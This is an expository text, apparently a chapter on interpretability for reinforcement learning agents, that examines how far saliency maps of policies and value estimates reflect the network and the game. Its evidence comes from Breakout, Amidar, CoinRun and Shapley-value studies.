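Xing and colleagues tested DIGR on Breakout, on the driving task, and on a gridworld in which a red agent must fetch a green object. The new policies performed about as well as the originals, and their gradient maps looked much cleaner. In the gridworld, they also scored the maps, counting the red agent and the green object as important and the empty tiles as unimportant, and leaving out the walls and the two distracting objects. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if a map ranks every important pixel above every unimportant one and 0.5 for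 a random map.

| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, original policy | 0.840 |
| Integrated gradients, original policy | 0.900 |
| Blur, original policy | 0.989 |
| Guided backpropagation, original policy | 0.993 |
| Plain gradient, DIGR policy | 0.997 |

Average saliency fell from 278.10 to 0.00 on unimportant tiles and rose from 56.04 to 72.52 on the important objects. This shows that a network can play well without the speckle in the original gradient map.

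However, the score depends on what people consider relevant, not on how any output changed. If an agent did respond to an empty tile, an accurate map would lose points for showing it. A map can also score well without reflecting the network. The empty tiles are black and the important objects are coloured, so a map of screen brightness alone should score close to 1. This may explain the high score for guided backpropagation, which can copy the image into the map.

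Some of the original disagreement may come from the formula for the gradient map. For policy probabilities π(a), Xing and colleagues use the absolute value of Σ π(a)·∂π(a)/∂x_i. This sum is half the derivative of Σ π(a)², which measures how concentrated the policy is on a few actions. With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, the sum equals (2p − 1)·∂p/∂x_i. At p = 0.5 the map is therefore zero everywhere, even if a pixel strongly influences the choice. The blur map uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, which is not zero in that case. The two maps could therefore disagree even if every probability were a linear function of the pixels.

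The new policy's clean gradient map explains the original agent only indirectly. Two policies can have the same action probabilities on frames from the game but different gradients. If a corner of the screen is always black, for example, their gradients there can differ without changing how they act. The map describes the new policy, and its information about the original comes mainly from the original's blur maps, which were used as training data.

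Xing and colleagues' robustness tests support this distinction. When they attacked the policies with four kinds of small, deliberately harmful input changes, the DIGR policies held up much better than the originals. Training a copy without the gradient penalty helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. Two policies that respond so differently to small changes cannot have the same gradients, even if they play equally well.

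If the new policy replaces the old one in the car, the objection is much weaker, because the map then describes the agent that is driving. The map's faithfulness to that agent still needs to be tested, because the published examples compare the new policy's gradient with a blur map from a different network, the original policy. The relevant test would blur patches of the new policy's input, including patches that the original's blur map left dark, measure the change in each action's probability, and compare it with g·d from the same policy. The penalty removes slopes at the dark pixels, but larger changes there could still have an effect. A policy could therefore have a clean gradient map because it no longer depends on the background, or because its response to the background has become flat only for small changes.

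## Whether the network's sensitivity matches the environment

A saliency map can agree with every measurement on the network and still mislead people about the game. Add a background lamp of brightness x3 to the two-input example:

V = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x1) − 0.5·ReLU(x2 − 0.2) + 0.3·x3

The gradient of the network's value estimate, V, with respect to the lamp's brightness is 0.3. A finite-difference check with a small step confirms this, and removing a lamp of full brightness from the input lowers V by 0.3, as the gradient predicts. But if the lamp is only decoration, removing it from the game doesn't change the available rewards.

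Training can easily produce such a term. Suppose lamps hang only in rooms near the exit, where the agent is about to collect a large reward. A visible lamp then predicts return well, so the extra term lowers the critic's training loss. The loss is the same whether lamps cause the reward or merely hang near it. V will be wrong if a lamp appears elsewhere, and anyone who concludes from the saliency map that lamps earn points will also be mistaken.

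### Editing the picture and editing the game

An Atari game keeps a hidden state that includes the positions of objects and the number of lives. A drawing routine turns this state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into outputs, and the agent's action changes the state. Atrey, Clary and Jensen, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use this chain to explain that blurring and occlusion are unusual because they edit the picture after the game has drawn it. An enemy can therefore vanish from the frame and still kill the agent on the next step. If the experimenter deletes the enemy from the game state instead, the game draws a frame without it, and the enemy can no longer kill the agent.

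| Edit | What V of the new frame shows | What the return shows if play continues |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the enemy from the frames only | Sensitivity to the enemy's pixels | Cost of not seeing the enemy |
| Delete the enemy from the game and redraw | Predicted benefit of its absence | Actual benefit of its absence |
| Add an enemy that the game does not draw | No change | Cost of a danger the agent cannot see |

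Editing the game state to move the player closer to one enemy also changes the player's distance from all the others, so a change in V may have several causes. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and contrast it with edits that preserve the concept under study, such as reflecting the whole Breakout screen so that a tunnel on the left becomes a tunnel on the right. For agents that take four frames as input, the experimenter can edit the state a few steps earlier and replay the same actions, so that the game renders all four frames after the edit.

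### Claims about agents, and three tests

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited common saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment, and none of the 21 based on gradient maps did.

To test whether a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, researchers added a pellet beside the route, and the agent passed it by. They also turned a triangular formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear it. To check a claim that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, researchers watched it play several games, in which it died mostly of suffocation.

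Many of the other claims would be hard to test as written. For example, the claim that a Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy doesn't specify what the agent would have done otherwise. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim name the salient objects, the representation the agent has supposedly learned, and the resulting behaviour. For the diver, one could predict that replacing it with an enemy in the game state would leave the Q-values nearly unchanged.

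Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested three claims of their own with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game state. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies, and computed gradient, blur and object-removal saliency maps.

In Breakout, a tunnel through the bricks was bright in the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer if moved left and brighter if moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

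This is evidence against the agent having a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but the saliency map may still describe the network correctly. The critic's estimates may also be correct. Breakout is nearly symmetric, so the best possible return should be about the same for a scene and its mirror image. But the critic estimates the return of its own agent, which may be worse at using tunnels on the left. Having the agent play on from both scenes would show whether its returns differ in the same way as V.

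In saliency maps for Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. In separate experiments, the researchers reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results of 50 games of up to 1,000 steps for each change. Every change altered the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score stayed close to its normal pattern over time.

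The map therefore correctly marked the score as affecting the agent, but its brightness did not show how much harm a false score would do. The result also makes it harder to say that the digits have no effect on reward. They do not move any enemies, but they change the agent's actions, which change the reward. If the display will stay false for the rest of the game, it would be reasonable to predict a drop in V.

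The researchers correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's brightness. For object-removal maps, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The text calls the correlations insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in the paper's table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. Neither description is reliable, because the p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, and neighbouring steps of a game are not. The researchers also set saliency to zero after a death and held the reward constant, which could create a correlation on its own.

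In Amidar, enemies near the player looked brighter in saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. In object-removal maps, however, an enemy's brightness had little consistent relation to its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of play. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations between distance and brightness were between −0.06 and 0.04.

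In the blur maps, all five enemies were slightly brighter when closer during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, although the paper's text reports no correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, a weak effect remained for only one of them. This would be expected if closeness usually coincides with something else that affects the network, such as a particular part of the maze. In the gradient maps, the correlations in ordinary play were weaker, between −0.05 and −0.15, and the figures after moving the enemies are all exactly zero, including the p-values. A regression with zero slope should give a p-value of 1, so these entries look more like a failed calculation than evidence about gradients. Distance was also a crude measure of danger, because the researchers added horizontal and vertical distance and ignored the walls.

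Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are better suited to exploration than to explanation. Their evidence covers only two games and three claims that they chose after watching for striking patterns, but it supports using a map to suggest an experiment, not to replace one. The tests do not show that the maps represent the network's derivatives inaccurately.

### A finite difference of the return

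To compare V with the game, choose a number z in the game state, such as the ball's horizontal position. Let o(z) be the frames that the game draws for it, and let G(z) be the agent's mean return from that state, with the same discount and reward scaling as in training. An experimenter can then compute three slopes:

- from the gradient: g·(o(z + h) − o(z − h)) / (2h)
- from the network: (V(o(z + h)) − V(o(z − h))) / (2h)
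- from the game: (G(z + h) − G(z − h)) / (2h)

If the change in the critic's output predicted by the gradient differs from the change measured by perturbing the input, the gradient does not describe the network at this step size. The critic's value estimates are wrong if that measured change differs from the actual change in return in the game, even if the saliency map accurately describes the critic.

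The slope from the game is expensive because returns are noisy. Suppose that single games from the two states give returns X and Y, each with variance σ², and let ρ be their correlation. Then

Var(X − Y) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²·(1 − ρ)

Averaging over n pairs of games divides this by n, and dividing the difference by 2h divides the variance by 4h²:

Var(slope) = σ²·(1 − ρ) / (2·n·h²)

If the games are independent, ρ is 0. Using the same random numbers in both games of a pair makes ρ positive, because lucky and unlucky events then tend to affect both returns, and so cancel in the difference. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 3 and the experimenter wants to estimate the difference between the two states with a standard error of 0.1. That takes 1,800 pairs of independent games, but only 180 pairs if shared random numbers raise ρ to 0.9.

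Starting both games with the same seed is often not enough. If one game draws an extra random number, for instance to place a new enemy, all its later draws are out of step with the other game's. It is safer to give each purpose its own random number at each time step, including the agent's choice of action. The program compares the number for that choice with the cumulative action probabilities, so similar probabilities usually lead to the same action in both games.

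Once the agent acts differently in the two games, the games diverge and the benefit shrinks. If the chance of this happening is proportional to h, then 1 − ρ is roughly proportional to h too. As h shrinks, the variance then grows as 1/h instead of 1/h², but small steps still require many samples.

The best step balances this noise against the truncation error h²·|G‴|/6. With ρ held fixed, minimising the mean squared error gives

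h* = (3s / |G‴|)^(1/3), where s = σ·√((1 − ρ)/n)

This formula is the same as the one for the best step in a network, except that sampling noise s replaces rounding error. For σ = 3, n = 1,000 and a third derivative of 1, the best step is 0.66 with independent games and 0.45 with correlated games (ρ = 0.9), compared with 0.0056 for a network in 32-bit arithmetic. Comparing the network's sensitivity with the game's therefore nearly always requires changes large enough to see.

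Discounting limits how much the later rewards in a long game add to the return. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, all rewards after step 1,000 add at most 0.99^1000/0.01, or about 0.004.

### Returns without a slope

The true return may have no slope to compare with the network's gradient. If moving the ball one pixel to the left makes the paddle miss it, the agent loses a life and the return drops abruptly. Randomness in the game or the policy can smooth the average return, because the chance of a miss may then change gradually with the ball's position.

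A worse problem arises when small differences between states keep growing. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, analyse control tasks with deterministic dynamics and policies. Suppose two starting states are a tiny distance δ apart and the distance after t steps is δ·e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly nearby paths separate. Discounting multiplies the effect of step t by γ^t, so that step contributes an amount proportional to δ·(γ·e^λ)^t to the difference in return.

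If γ·e^λ is below 1, these contributions add up to a multiple of δ, and the difference in return shrinks at least in proportion to δ. If it is above 1, the gap grows faster than discounting reduces it. After about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps the paths are fully apart, and the remaining rewards can differ by an amount of order

γ^T / (1 − γ) = δ^p / (1 − γ), with p = −log γ / λ

Since p is less than 1, dividing by δ can give a ratio that grows without limit as δ shrinks. This can happen if the distance doubles in fewer than 69 steps when γ = 0.99, or in fewer than about 7 steps when γ = 0.9.

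In one of the paper's examples, the state is a number between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies it by a factor θ above 1 and clips the result to that range, and the cost of a step is the state's absolute value. With θ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is 0 when starting at 0, because the state stays there. It is 3.9 when starting at about 0.001 and 1.4 when starting at about 0.000001. The slope measured from 0 is therefore about 4,000 at the first distance and 1.4 million at the second. A central difference around 0 would be 0 at both distances, because starting points equally far on either side have the same total cost.

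The theorem gives a worst case, so rapid separation of trajectories does not prove that a particular return is rough. For example, a constant cost gives a constant return even when the motion is chaotic. In the example with the doubling state, the slope diverges only at 0.

Wang, Herbert and Gao's experiments provide indirect evidence, because they vary the policy's parameters instead of the starting state. The total-cost curve was smooth for an inverted pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the researchers estimated p at 0.43 with γ = 0.9. For a hopping robot, the curve was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and very jagged at 0.99. Each total was a sum over 1,000 steps, and the researchers note that finite sums are differentiable if the dynamics are. The jagged curves therefore show extreme roughness at the parameter changes tested, which is enough to make a measured slope useless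 for predicting the effect of larger changes.

A neural network with finite weights has bounded slopes, so V cannot exactly match a jump or an unbounded slope in the true return, though it may still be close on average. Near such points, it makes more sense to compare how a specified change, such as moving the ball by two pixels, affects V and the true return than to compare their derivatives.

### Accurate values with inaccurate slopes

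Even where the true return is smooth, a critic can estimate values accurately but get their slopes wrong, because ordinary training has no target for the slope and barely penalises small fluctuations in V.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, studied this problem for slopes with respect to actions. In some algorithms for continuous control, the actor improves by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action, so the critic's values are not used directly at all. Let e(s, a) be the true Q-value minus the critic's estimate. They prove that the error in the resulting policy gradient is at most

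L / (1 − γ) · E‖∂e/∂a‖

where L limits how sharply the policy can change with its parameters. The bound contains the slope of the error and not its size. A critic that is wrong by the same amount for every action would therefore do no harm, whereas one with tiny but rapidly varying errors could.

In a pendulum task, they then fixed a randomly initialised actor, trained critics for it, and differentiated the simulator to get the true gradient of the return with respect to the action. The critic trained in the usual way, by temporal differences, failed completely to predict this gradient. A second critic, also trained to match gradients, became steadily more accurate at predicting it. Its loss was the length of the temporal-difference error's gradient with respect to the action, plus 0.2 times the error itself. They kept the error term because training on the gradient term alone had led to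 degenerate solutions.

This is the most direct evidence on the subject, but it covers one simple task with a random policy, four training runs and no pixels. A critic for Atari has 28,224 inputs, and the training frames vary in only a small fraction of the possible directions, which is reason to expect its pixel slopes to be even less accurate. D'Oro and Jaśkowski note that conventional agents still learn reasonably good policies despite such gradients, so good play is weak evidence that a critic's slopes match the environment.

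### The false coin in CoinRun

A study of a CoinRun agent came closer to connecting a map of V with events in a game. In this platform game, the agent must dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. Only the coin gives a reward, so V estimates the chance of success, discounted by 0.999 per step. The agent sees one 64 × 64 colour frame at a time and has no memory, but two small squares in the corner of the frame encode its speed. It trained for about 2 billion steps.

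The researchers applied integrated gradients to the third of five convolutional layers, using all-zero activations as the baseline and ten points to approximate the integral. They then reduced the attributions to a small number of features with non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses many channels as combinations of a few. They identified detectors for buzzsaws, coins and enemies by looking at the frames that activated each feature most strongly. In one frame, the ten largest combinations of feature and position accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total absolute attribution.

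Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, as expected. But a buzzsaw sometimes had a positive and a negative attribution at neighbouring positions. The researchers' best guess is collinearity, meaning that several features occur together so often that training cannot separate their effects. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If V should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions give the same predictions on ordinary frames, but the wall's attribution is positive in the first and negative in the second.

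A finite-difference check would confirm either network's saliency map. Testing the networks on a level with a coin but no long wall would distinguish them, because V would rise by 1 point in the first and by 3 in the second. The study did not run this test, so collinearity is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the odd signs.

To find mistakes in V, the researchers looked for steps at which the game went much better or worse than V had predicted. At one step, V jumped from 95 to 98 per cent and fell back immediately. The map attributed the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which had activated the coin feature. At another step, V dropped from 94 to 85 per cent when the agent, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature.

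The false coin is a real example of the problem illustrated by the lamp. If the attribution is right, V responded to scenery that had no effect on the reward, so an accurate map had to show the scenery as raising V. The sudden change in V supports this explanation, but redrawing the frame with a different background would test it directly. If the explanation is right, V should stay at about 95 per cent. The agent's behaviour did not change, so an experiment that recorded only wins and losses would probably have missed the error.

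The strongest test in the study removed a feature from the network. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature among the layer's channels, the matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ/‖v‖²

deletes the part of the activations along v and leaves everything at right angles to it. The researchers built P into the weights of the next layer, did the same in another copy for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent in a game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause:

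| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature raised failures at buzzsaws from 37 levels to 1,276 and left the other failures about as rare as before. This is good evidence that the researchers labelled the feature correctly and that the agent uses it to avoid buzzsaws. The edit for left-moving enemies was less precise, since failures at right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise.

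When buzzsaws were invisible, they caused the agent to fail 32.20 per cent of levels. The edit produced about 39 per cent of the increase in failures caused by invisible buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit could not raise this share above roughly 50 per cent without harming other abilities. A map of the one feature was therefore correct about what the feature detects but incomplete as an account of how the network detects buzzsaws.

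The edited layer feeds both the policy and V. The failure rates measure the result of the agent's actions, so they do not test whether the attributions to V had the right size or sign. Testing that would require applying the same edit, recording the change in V on each frame, and comparing it with the change in success rate from the same point in the level.

The invisible buzzsaws also illustrate the opposite error from the false coin. A hidden saw greatly lowers the chance of success, but the frame looks the same as it would without a saw, so V cannot respond to it and no map of V can mark it. This also happened in the normal game when an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw and the agent, which has no memory, jumped too far and hit it.

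Training on fewer levels made it easier for the network to rely on scenery. In the first of two runs, an agent trained on only 100 levels completed 99.96 per cent of them but 61.81 per cent of new ones. Its V rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that the agent had memorised how much time was left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. In the corresponding run with 100,000 training levels, the agent completed 99.25 per cent of new levels. Two researchers also judged far more of its features interpretable, although they could partly guess how many levels each agent had trained on. Testing V on new levels is therefore an easy way to find cues that predict reward only in training.

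### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

A map of V concerns only the estimate of the agent's return, though people often want it to explain why the agent acted as it did or why it succeeded. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes the agent's choice of action (behaviour), the return it obtains (outcome) and an estimate of that return (prediction).

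The framework credits each feature of the state with a Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. This is the average change in a result when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. For behaviour, the result is the probability of an action given the features revealed so far. For predictions, it is the average value estimate over the visited states that share those features. For outcomes, it is the return the agent collects when it acts on only the revealed features whenever it is in the state being explained, and sees all features in every other state.

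In an example from the paper, a car follows road signs that show the direction and distance of its goal. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10. At the first junction the sign shows "right, 10 miles", and the car can expect a return of 8. At the second it shows "left, 2 miles", and the expected return is 9. The table gives the credit for each of the two features, which is the same for direction and distance:

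| What is explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return obtained | 0 | 2.5 |
| Estimate of the return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, both roads lead to the goal in the same number of moves, so the sign changes the car's turn without changing its return. The sign still lowers the estimated return from 8.5, the average over both junctions, to 8. At the second junction, a car that cannot see the sign turns at random. Turning left gives a return of 9, and turning right takes the car off the map for a return of −1, so the average return is 4. Seeing the sign therefore raises the average return by 5, or 2.5 for each feature.

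Noughts and crosses gives a sharper contrast. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the expected return is 0 in every position. When the player has to block a line immediately, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because a player who could not see them might lose. No square gets any credit for the prediction, since the estimate is 0 whatever the board shows. A blank map of V would therefore be correct, but it would not mean that the opponent's marks were unimportant for choosing a move.

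These outcome values measure the benefit of information in an unchanged game, whereas a finite difference of the return compares two game states. Making the buzzsaws invisible was close to an outcome test, because the saws stayed in place and only the agent's view of them changed. Deleting the saws from the levels would have measured their danger instead.

Shapley values can also disagree with a finite difference on the network for a good reason. Suppose V depends only on x1, but x2 always equals x1 during play. Learning x2 then reveals x1, so the framework's preferred version divides the credit equally between them, even though changing x2 alone does not change V. A common alternative fills in the hidden features independently and gives x2 no credit, but it feeds the network combinations that never occur. This example illustrates Beechey and colleagues' caution that Shapley values do not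 reveal causal mechanisms.

Exact calculation is possible only for small problems, because n features have 2^n subsets. The largest example in the paper, a 4 × 4 version of Minesweeper, has 16 features and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to predict the values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions by solving a weighted least-squares problem. It proves that if the model is flexible enough, the best solution gives the exact values in every state the policy visits. The proof does not guarantee that training finds that solution, so the learned values need checking against exact ones in a game small enough to compute them.
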